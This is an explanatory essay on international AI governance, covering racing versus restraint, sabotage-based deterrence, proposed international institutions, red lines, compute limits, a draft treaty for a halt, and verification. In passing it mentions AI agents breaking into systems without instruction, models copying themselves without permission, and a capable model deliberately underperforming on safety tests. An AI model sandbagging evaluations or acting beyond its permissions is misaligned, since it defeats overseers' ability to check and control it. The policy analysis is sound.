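Nobody knows what level of capability would make an AI system uncontrollable, or whether there is a single level. A company that builds a slightly more capable model may add only a little to the risk, but it keeps much of the profit. Its choice resembles the decision about an extra €1 chip. The experiments suggest that arguments about which systems could cause a catastrophe matter more for cooperation than arguments about whether it would kill a tenth of humanity or all of it.

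But the students knew that a threshold existed and that missing it would cost them at least €10. Many people are unsure whether AI has such a threshold. The experiments therefore don't show that cooperation would survive disagreement about whether AI can cause a catastrophe.

The students also played only once, as ten equals, without inspections or penalties. A few powerful states that deal with each other for decades can reward restraint and punish cheating, which should make cooperation easier. But AI may be harder in another way, because one state's extra caution might not make up for another's recklessness, whereas a player who gave extra chips could make up for someone else's missing ones.

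Players facing an uncertain threshold still cooperated to some extent, even though self-interest should have led them to buy nothing. They bought about eight chips each on average, and the most common choice was ten, the number available at the low price. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold. States may likewise adopt modest measures such as incident reporting even if they cannot agree on more demanding ones.

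Research into which AI systems are dangerous could help, but it might have to remove most of the uncertainty before it changed anyone's behaviour. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for example, restricts trade with countries that don't join. In the two-state game with a 2% risk, a penalty of more than 4 for racing alone would make holding back the best reply to a rival that holds back.

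### The case for racing

Supporters of racing think that splitting the prize is unrealistic, because coming second could mean losing everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, break their argument into four assumptions:

1. It is feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.
3. A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
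4. A rival is already racing or is likely to.

If AI systems can rapidly improve their successors, even a lead of a few months could become decisive.

Many American supporters of racing fear that China's government would use a lead in AI to entrench authoritarian rule around the world. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. A Chinese official who reads that recommendation has grounds to expect the United States to race, and to wonder what it would do with the power to dominate China. Each government can therefore think of its own programme as defensive.

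Fear of domination makes trust harder even when both sides take the risk of catastrophe seriously. If a state left behind loses a further 10 unless there is a catastrophe, then at a 20% risk of catastrophe, the confidence it needs in the other side's restraint before holding back itself rises from 44% to 71%. A promise that nobody can check won't provide much of that confidence, so cooperation depends heavily on verification, each side's means of checking that the other complies.

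The argument for racing is most persuasive when the rival is certain to race. Most of the danger then exists whether or not a state joins the race, and a state that holds back gives up the benefits and any say in how the winner uses the technology. A government that thinks its rival is more reckless might even reduce the overall risk by developing the technology first.

### Replies to the case for racing

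Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring a decisive advantage. A country with today's best AI might easily defeat one whose AI was many generations behind, but not one whose AI was slightly behind. A large lead would also be hard to keep, because rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, or steal the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop a determined attack by a leading state. A rival that was about to lose could also attack the leader's data centres.

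If AI systems improve one another quickly enough to give a country a decisive advantage, its government may also lose control of them. The advantage would not be worth having if nobody controlled the systems.

Racing also leaves less time to make AI safe, pass laws and conduct diplomacy. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. AI that could locate nuclear submarines might also tempt a state to strike first, or make its rival fear that it would.

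These points weaken the case for racing, but they don't show that racing would be irrational for every state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by lowering the payoffs from joint racing and from racing alone, and raising the payoff from joint restraint. Their arguments support the direction of each change, but not its size. In the two-state game, halving the prize to 5 lowers the risk threshold from 10% to 5.6%, so at a risk of 2% the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

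Even in the final version of the argument, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Its proponents don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is. They argued in 2025 that there was no real race to AGI yet, since governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. They also cited a study that found no good evidence that China was racing to build AGI. A government that starts racing because it assumes its rival will could therefore cause the race it fears. This is a good reason not to start a race, but much less useful to a government that already has strong evidence of a secret rival project.

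### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other without any promises. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state that tried to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. States that expected this would have little reason to start such a project.

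Deterrence is attractive because it doesn't depend on trust. At a 2% risk in the two-state game, racing alone brings 9 and joint restraint brings 5. If sabotage leaves a racer with nothing, racing alone becomes worse than joint restraint once sabotage succeeds more than 44% of the time. This calculation leaves out the harm from any war that follows.

One objection is that escalation may become hard to avoid. Governments will probably protect their most important AI projects better as the stakes rise, and might use AI to find and fix security flaws. If rivals can no longer sabotage a project secretly or disable it with a cyberattack, they could stop it only with missiles. A state might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there.

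A threat to attack a rival's AI project also has to be believable. A government will risk war to stop a project only if it thinks the project is extremely dangerous or would give its rival a decisive advantage, and its rival has to know that it thinks so. Governments that disagree about the risk of AI might therefore misjudge each other's threats. It's also hard to say which projects should provoke an attack, because AI improves gradually and nobody knows where the danger begins. Depending on where they draw the line, governments could fail to stop a dangerous project or end up attacking ordinary research.

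Deterrence would probably not last either. Better algorithms and chips reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability, and developers may learn to spread training across many sites, so eventually there might be no large data centre to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states preparing to sabotage each other might build AI systems designed to seek power over an enemy, which could make those systems harder to control.

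Whether deterrence is worth trying is an open question, since an unrestrained race could also lead to war. Deterrence might buy time for negotiations, or create so much hostility that negotiations fail. If negotiations produced an agreed limit, both sides would at least know which projects might provoke an attack.

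## Designs for an international AI institution

States that distrust each other can still cooperate if an organisation gathers the facts, checks what they do or runs a joint project for them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 proposals for new organisations of this kind and sorts them by function. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) grouped the functions into four possible bodies: a scientific commission, an organisation that sets standards and might monitor compliance, a partnership that spreads access to AI, and a joint safety research project. Several of these researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such bodies would oversee.

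Instead of creating a new organisation, governments can regulate at home, as Australia plans to, or give the work to an existing body. The review warns that proposals modelled on organisations created decades ago may underestimate how strongly governments now prefer to adapt existing institutions.

| Function | What goes in | What the body decides | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Published research, and whatever data companies share | What the evidence shows | Nothing |
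| Certification | National laws and records of their enforcement | Whether a country's regulator meets the standard | Nothing directly, but members can restrict trade with countries that fail |
| Inspection | Declarations, site visits and readings from equipment | Whether a state has kept its commitments | Access, where the state has agreed to it |
| Emergency response | Reports of incidents | Whether to raise the alarm and what to advise | At most, prompt notice from its members |
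| Joint research or development | Money, staff, chips and models | What to build and who may use it | Little outside its own laboratories, unless members ban rival projects |

### Scientific assessment

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review published research but do none for the panel itself. Governments then go through the key documents line by line and can change the wording, but only in ways that fit the scientists' underlying report. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. A government that has approved the text finds it harder to dispute the facts later. The IPCC has done much better at establishing what is happening to the climate than at getting anyone to cut emissions, which it has no power to order.

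Almost two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC, according to one of the critics in *International AI Institutions*, and an AI panel would have less earlier work to draw on. Evidence would also be harder to get, because AI companies hold much of it, whereas climate scientists can take their own measurements. Line-by-line approval is slow, and a panel that took several years over each report would be describing obsolete models. Ho and colleagues thought that lighter, less official panels might keep up better with AI development.

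Governments have since built one of each kind. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, leaves the wording to its experts, while the UN's scientific panel has a more formal mandate. Neither can make a company hand over data. An older idea, a Global AI Observatory with a standard incident database and a register of the most important systems, therefore looks more useful than another expert review, though it would depend on laws that require companies to report.

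### Standards, and the certification of national regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits whether each country's aviation authority applies them. ICAO can't ground an airline, but other countries can refuse the airline's flights, and few airlines can do without foreign airports.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A few states would found it, agree on minimum standards and have it check each member's laws and enforcement. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

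*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes two versions of enforcement. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to impose the trade restrictions. In the strong version, a country must write them into its own law before it can get a certificate. Governments usually have to act together to punish a rule-breaker, and each hopes that the others will bear the cost. The strong version would make punishment the default, which governments could avoid only by acting together. According to Harack, neither version needs a treaty.

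The incentive to join grows with the size of the members' markets. Suppose a country earns $30 billion a year from exports that contain AI, couldn't find other buyers for any that members refused, and would pay $10 billion a year to meet the standards. Joining is worthwhile once the members buy more than a third of those exports. A club of small economies would therefore attract almost no other countries. One that included the European Union or the United States might attract many, though a country with a huge home market could still stay out.

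Under certification, national regulators inspect companies, so foreign officials needn't see the companies' secrets. The weakness is that everybody relies on the regulator in the developer's home country. For example, America's aviation regulator was among the most respected in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people before the world's regulators grounded the aircraft. A government that sees its AI companies as national champions could also leave much of the checking to them.

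The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can see where a car was assembled, but not whether its engineers used an uncertified model to design it. Restrictions on AI services that foreign companies sell directly would be easier to enforce.

The proposal also has a large gap. As Trager, Kreps and Harack summarise it in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, it excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. National laws often do the same. The EU's AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for defence or national security, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exemptions across its sample, with unpublished rules often covering the exempt systems instead. Harack defends the exclusion on the grounds that civilian AI seems to be ahead of military AI and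 that arms control is slow. Those are fair reasons to start with civilian systems, but a government that took over its leading laboratory could move the most dangerous work outside the scheme.

Nobody has built such an organisation. The closest equivalents are national AI safety institutes, which agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to form a network, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which most major developers have accepted. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, says other countries haven't copied the EU's rules on AI, though it was once common to expect them to copy EU rules. Technical standards may be more promising, because engineers from the United States and China readily work together on them, though their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical standards.

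### Inspection

Many people who want stronger oversight ask for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. States declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors visit sites to check that none has gone missing. If the agency's board decides that a state has broken its commitments, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't punish the state itself.

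The International Atomic Energy Agency has a mixed record. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and inspections are one of several reasons. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites inspectors were visiting, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and later tested a bomb. The agency also gained its powers slowly. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and got stronger inspection rights only in 1997, after Iraq's programme was discovered.

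In 2023 the heads of OpenAI proposed an authority for superintelligence that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a version based on hardware. AI chips would report, both to their owner and directly to an international agency, how much computation they perform. The agency and its member states would agree on limits, each member would make those limits law, and members would restrict sales of advanced chips to non-members.

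The main obstacle is political. Chatham House argues that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Critics in *International AI Institutions* suggest the same agency's advisory missions as a milder precedent. These missions assess whether a country is ready to run a nuclear programme securely. They are much closer to certification than to arms control, so although they might help a willing government, they wouldn't reassure its rivals.

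### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments built the atomic bomb. Officials often know less about AI systems than the people they regulate. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which Chatham House says is less than major laboratories spend in a week. Private ownership has one advantage for regulators, because companies, unlike armies, will give up some freedom to keep customers and investors.

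AI models are also easy to copy. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know what to look for, and stolen uranium leaves a gap in the stock. When a thief copies a model, nothing goes missing. Inspectors therefore have to concentrate on the chips and the training, because it may be impossible to control a model once it has been trained.

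The technology also changes much faster. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years and about $3,000 in eleven, the time between the IAEA's opening and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The trend may not last that long, but an agency that developed as slowly as the IAEA would probably be monitoring the wrong computers.

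Finally, billions of people use AI every day, while the world has only a few hundred nuclear power reactors. Two critics compare indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating the idea of nuclear fission. The usual answer is to oversee only frontier AI, but the models that count as frontier keep changing, and last year's may now be outdated and available to anyone.

The nuclear comparison works best for chips, because only a few countries can make the most advanced ones and a very large data centre is hard to hide. The nuclear precedent therefore gives some support to inspecting the largest training runs, but very little to the hope that an agency could control models that already exist.

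### Emergency response

Reactor number four at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, states had used the IAEA as a forum to negotiate and agree a convention that obliges them to notify each other of nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross borders.

An AI emergency body would collect reports, work out what had happened, and alert governments and companies. One proposal would model the alerts on Interpol's "red notices" and let developers dispute warnings about their systems before an arbitration board. At a minimum, the body would keep a list of people who can be reached by phone, which would have helped with OpenAI's unread email about the Medicare breach. Detectors in Sweden picked up fallout from Chernobyl, but other countries have no similar way to detect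 a break-in by an AI agent. The evidence may be in logs that only the developer or the victim can read.

Past emergencies suggest that informal networks often act faster than official ones. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and an independent researcher stopped its spread by buying a domain name. The World Health Organization declared an emergency over Covid-19 in January 2020, but it couldn't enforce anything, and governments responded separately. Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety institutes to have formal powers in a crisis, with triggers agreed and methods for shutting down models prepared in advance.

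All of this would be most useful against misuse and against failures that people notice quickly. An emergency body can't respond to something nobody has reported, and OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only after it had ended.

### Joint research

CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, has run since 1954. Member states contribute roughly according to their income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN publishes its results and has built machines that no single European country would have paid for. But discoveries like the Higgs boson have no military or commercial use, so members lose little by sharing them. ITER, a fusion project whose members include the United States, Russia and China, has kept rivals working together, but it is years late and far over budget.

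Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project on this model, with its own computing power and engineers, and access to companies' models. Companies may refuse that access for fear of leaks, but some work, such as testing how a model behaves, needs only the ability to send it questions. Research into a model's internal workings needs its weights, though an older model would often do. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, which joint appointments could partly prevent. Other critics doubt that a crash programme can work at all when researchers don't agree on what the problem is. That would be a good argument against funding a single research plan, but a weaker one against funding many.

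The term "CERN for AI" covers quite different proposals. LAION, a nonprofit that promotes open AI research, wants the United States and its allies to build a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips and make the results open source. Others mean a closed laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to build the most powerful systems.

### A framework convention with later protocols

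*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, is the most complete attempt to combine these functions. It proposes that states first sign a general treaty on aims and procedures, then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. This approach has had mixed results. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained few firm duties, but the Montreal Protocol followed only two years later. The 1992 climate convention has also led to protocols and agreements, but they still fall far short of what the problem requires.

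The protocol they want first would deal with catastrophic risk. It sorts AI systems into four tiers:

1. Systems with negligible global risk need no international rules.
2. Systems with manageable risk need a licence, which national authorities grant under common standards.
3. Only a joint international laboratory may build and run systems with tolerable but higher risk.
4. Nobody may build systems with unacceptable risk until better safeguards exist.

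A council of governments would set the boundaries between tiers and decide on sanctions. A scientific commission would assess the risks, an agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The laboratory would need the council's permission for each of its most advanced systems. The laboratory might have almost nothing to do if AI turned out to be easy to control, but even it would have to hold back if capabilities advanced much faster than safety.

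The risk is hard to measure. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor core typically must be below one in 10,000 a year. A 10% risk of AI catastrophe, spread over the rest of the century, is about 14 times that annual limit, and the outcome would be far worse. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% over the same period would fall well below the limit. Under the proposal, regulators would rely on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range when scientists disagree, so the commission would face heavy pressure over appointments.

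The plan's flexibility is still a strength, since states could sign up to the easy parts while arguing about the rest, but they could also agree to the easy parts and go no further. The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI and human rights. It is open to countries outside Europe and may cover frontier models, but each country can decide how the convention applies to private companies.

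### Who would own and control a joint project

The most ambitious version of the joint laboratory is the Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would run the world's only advanced AI facility. Everyone else would have to stay below a compute threshold, a limit on the computing power used to train a model. MAGIC would share breakthroughs only after proving them safe, according to *International AI Institutions*.

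The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which never took effect. The United States proposed it in 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. MAGIC has the same problem of timing. The leading companies would have to give up their models, staff and lead. They would want proof that everyone else had stopped first, while everyone else would want proof that the leading companies had already given these up.

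A consortium like Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, would require fewer concessions from the leading country. The United States had the best technology in 1964 and wanted partners to share the cost. Votes were based on investment, so the American member began with 61%, but important decisions also needed some support from others. Its share shrank as more countries joined, and permanent agreements in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. An AI consortium on these lines could start with the United States and the countries that supply its chips and equipment. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a rival, Intersputnik. That split did no harm, but a similar one in AI could lead to a better-funded race between two consortia.

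Bostrom's open global investment model is the design closest to current arrangements. Private companies would continue to develop AGI under the host country's regulation, but investors from anywhere, including foreign governments, could buy shares in them. Foreigners with a stake in the leading company's success would have less reason to sabotage it or build a competitor. The model needs no treaty, so it is the easiest design to start. However, it offers the least to people without money to invest, and foreign shareholders can't do much if the host government changes the rules or seizes the company.

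A joint body could also lead without banning anyone, by holding most of the world's frontier computing power. If it had 60% of the chips and its largest rival had 10%, it could spend two-thirds of its capacity on safety and still put twice as much as that rival into new capabilities. This margin would disappear if the outsiders pooled their 40%, or if one of them found a much more efficient algorithm.

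| Design | Who owns it | Who votes | Who gets the model | Who could end up with too much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states | Unsettled | Nobody outside until it is proven safe | Whoever controls the only facility |
| Intelsat-style consortium | States or their chosen companies, by investment | Members, by share | Members and paying users | The largest investor |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, within the host country's law | Customers | The host government or the company's managers |
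| Body with most computing power | Member states | Depends on its charter | Members, on agreed terms | The body itself, or the states where its chips are |

In an international AI project, voting rights may matter less than where the hardware is. If the chips and the weights are all in one country, its government can quickly seize them regardless of the charter. The members could spread the hardware over several countries and divide the digital keys, so that no government could run the model alone. They could also make it harder to start a system than to stop one. If deployment required 80% of the votes but any members with 20% could order a shutdown, no single bloc could easily turn the project against the others. Such a project would be slow, and its members would need to be confident that nobody outside it was moving faster.

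Concentrating development in a single project has other drawbacks. A thief needs to break into only one laboratory, and if its researchers have a mistaken idea about safety, there may be no competitor to notice. But a single project also removes most of the pressure to cut corners. People who mainly fear racing will tend to prefer MAGIC, while those who mainly fear a permanent tyranny have good reason to prefer several projects under common rules. An organisation that starts as a shared safety laboratory, with no monopoly, would at least let governments learn whether they can run an institution together before they trust it with more responsibility.

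### Whether a crisis has to come first

Wilkinson and colleagues think that better-designed institutions won't overcome the present deadlock. The United States and China each want to win, other countries want access to the technology, and companies have far more money and expertise than their regulators. In their view, a durable system may become possible only after a disaster makes inaction untenable. They don't wish for a disaster, but they argue that governments should have treaties drafted, red lines agreed and experts in contact beforehand, so that they can act before attention moves on.

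Past crises give them some support. Cold War tensions blocked binding rules on nuclear safety until Chernobyl, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board. But the paper's own cases include failures. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count, yet it led to few lasting arrangements for handling similar threats. The WannaCry cyberattack changed how Britain handles such attacks but did little for international governance.

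Chatham House concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers alike, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist. An AI disaster might meet none of these conditions. If an American company's agents shut down Chinese hospitals, the two governments could easily disagree about whether it was an accident or an attack. The break-ins of 2026, which came a few months after the paper, have not led to an international regulator so far.

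Governments have also created some regimes without a disaster first. They founded ICAO in the 1940s because they expected air travel to grow, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 set rules for a technology that was only ten years old. But a limit on frontier AI would require the leading powers to give up something they badly want, which neither ICAO nor the treaty did. The crisis argument is therefore much stronger for inspection and a joint monopoly than for scientific panels, incident reporting or technical standards, some of which governments have already begun.

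Cass-Beggs and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same danger. They want institutions in place early, partly because frightened governments may adopt bad rules in a hurry. Poorer countries, for example, had little say in the 2008 reforms but had to live with the results. The two camps recommend much the same preparation, but they differ on whether governments should try to make binding commitments before a disaster happens. Waiting makes sense only if people can recover from the first great AI disaster.

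## Agreements to slow, limit or halt development, and how compliance would be checked

An agreement could restrict particular uses of AI, models with particular abilities, the pace of development, or development itself. The mildest restrictions are often not the easiest to check. Inspectors can find a building full of chips much more easily than they can find out how the software in a weapon will behave.

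### Red lines

A red line is a ban on a specific use or behaviour of AI. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, issued a Global Call for AI Red Lines and asked governments to agree on bans by the end of 2026. Their examples included bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. The American and Chinese presidents had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

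A government gives up little by accepting such a ban if it never wanted to do what the ban forbids, but compliance can be very hard to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rated whether states could verify several kinds of agreement today and after five years of serious effort. For rules on what data centres compute, the rating was "no" today and "yes" after five years. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, it rose only from "very limited" to "limited", because weapons move around and armies won't let rivals study the software inside them. Rules on cyberweapons are even harder to verify, since states can build them in secret and victims often can't tell who attacked them.

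Bans on what AI systems do by themselves are also difficult because a developer can break them without meaning to. OpenAI didn't tell its agents to break into Hugging Face, so a treaty against hacking by AI would not have changed its intentions. To prevent such cases, a treaty would have to require precautions, such as isolating test systems from the internet, and inspectors would check them. A ban without these requirements would still be useful, because it would give other governments an agreed reason to object when somebody violates it.

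### Agreements triggered by a dangerous ability

States could instead let development continue until a model shows a dangerous ability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives an example in which developers would test each future frontier model for how much it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it, and show with further tests that it had done so, before releasing the model widely.

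People who disagree about the risk could accept an agreement like this. Someone who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away expects it to impose almost no burden until then, while someone who expects them next year also expects the restrictions to start then.

If an agreement relies on testing models, governments need to know that the tested model is the one the developer will release, that testing won't leak secrets, and that the test measures the right thing. Some chips can help with the first two by running only code that both sides have approved, in a sealed area where neither can see the other's data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected basic versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state. Chips can't ensure that a test measures the right thing, and a capable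 model might deliberately do badly on it.

The trigger may also come too late. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit abilities directly, but point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A model that fails a test already exists, so governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which would be much more invasive than controlling training alone.

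### Coordinated pacing

Pacing means slowing development without stopping it. Employees of AI companies argued for it in an open letter in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

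One way to slow development would be to freeze the amount of computing power that developers may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that this amount has been growing four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Together, these trends have the same effect as a twelve- to fifteenfold annual increase in computing power. A freeze would leave only the threefold gain from algorithms. If ability depends on the two combined, progress that used to take one year would take a little over two. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. They might improve more slowly, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, or faster, if AI did more of the research.

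No country could keep to such a pace alone for long. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. By those estimates, an agreement between the two would provide useful time even if nobody else joined, but far too little if making superintelligence safe takes decades.

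Each side would also want proof that the other had slowed down. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post in the Substack newsletter amodo, argues that technical tools could provide this proof without naive trust.

### A draft treaty for a halt

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Nate Soares heads, wrote a complete treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary. It would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

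The main limits are on training, which they measure by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP):

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must first submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
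- Post-training, which means further training of an existing model, is illegal above 10²³.

The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵. Companies could keep running the models they have, but couldn't train a new one with even a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-4. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have, since it made the major powers scrap dozens of warships.

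Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory might own that many, but very few individuals do. The table uses figures from Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Target for registering clusters this large |
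|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |

So someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the lower limit in a week, but would need two years to reach the upper one. The timetable in the last column conflicts with the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The commentary, which allows two years for the smallest clusters, is probably more realistic.

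Limits on computing power would not be enough if algorithms kept improving, so the treaty would also restrict research. The restrictions would cover research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that could escape monitoring, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Some of this research would need supervision and some would be illegal to conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

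### Who decides, and what happens to violators

A council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only when they agree. A technical body would do the daily work, and in an emergency its head could change the limits for up to thirty days. Other countries could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members.

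Under this arrangement, a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so either founder could block an inspection of itself. The treaty partly makes up for this serious weakness by requiring both founders to run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body learns. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, has the same training limits but a council of 15 that can order an inspection by majority vote. That would be fairer to smaller countries and harder for a suspect to block, but the two leading powers may be less willing to accept a system in which they can be outvoted.

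A member that suspects another can demand an explanation within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. If these fail, members may take "Protective Actions" against anyone working towards superintelligence, including countries that have not joined. They could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members may use force only as a last resort, must explain it publicly and must stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate.

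A country may leave the agreement after twelve months' notice, but it must first remove or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later worked towards superintelligence, members could still attack the project. Scher and his colleagues wanted to make it harder for a country to leave the way North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

They don't expect governments to adopt all of this at once. In their illustrative sequence, the United States and China first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical services, and begin tracking chips at home. Next, they open secure channels between officials and warn each other before large training runs. The two countries then negotiate limits and test ways to check them before the full agreement begins.

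Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's technological lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. In the July 2026 version, they still acknowledged that the political will for the agreement did not exist.

### How states would check compliance

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research, checking compliance with an AI agreement means finding out where the chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. The first two matter most for a limit on training.

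| Step | What it can establish | What it may expose | Whether it works today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | How many a country has, and roughly where | Suppliers, customers and secret sites | Yes for large sites, much less well for small clusters |
| Declaring data centres | What each state claims to have | The scale of its computing, including some military computing | Yes |
| Inspecting sites | That declared chips exist and stay where they are | Equipment, layouts and anything else inspectors see | Yes, if states let inspectors in |
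| Checking what chips did | That nobody ran a forbidden training run | Models, data and code, unless the method hides them | Not reliably |
| National intelligence | Signs of undeclared sites and projects | The sources and methods of the country that is spying | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What insiders know about violations | Trade and state secrets that insiders know | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably |

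AI chips are relatively easy to locate because so few companies make them. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs for this. Sales records therefore show where most chips first went. Ten thousand H100 chips also draw about seven megawatts, not counting cooling, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site that size. They expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips.

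Smuggled chips are the biggest gap in the records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, running together in one data centre, could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours.

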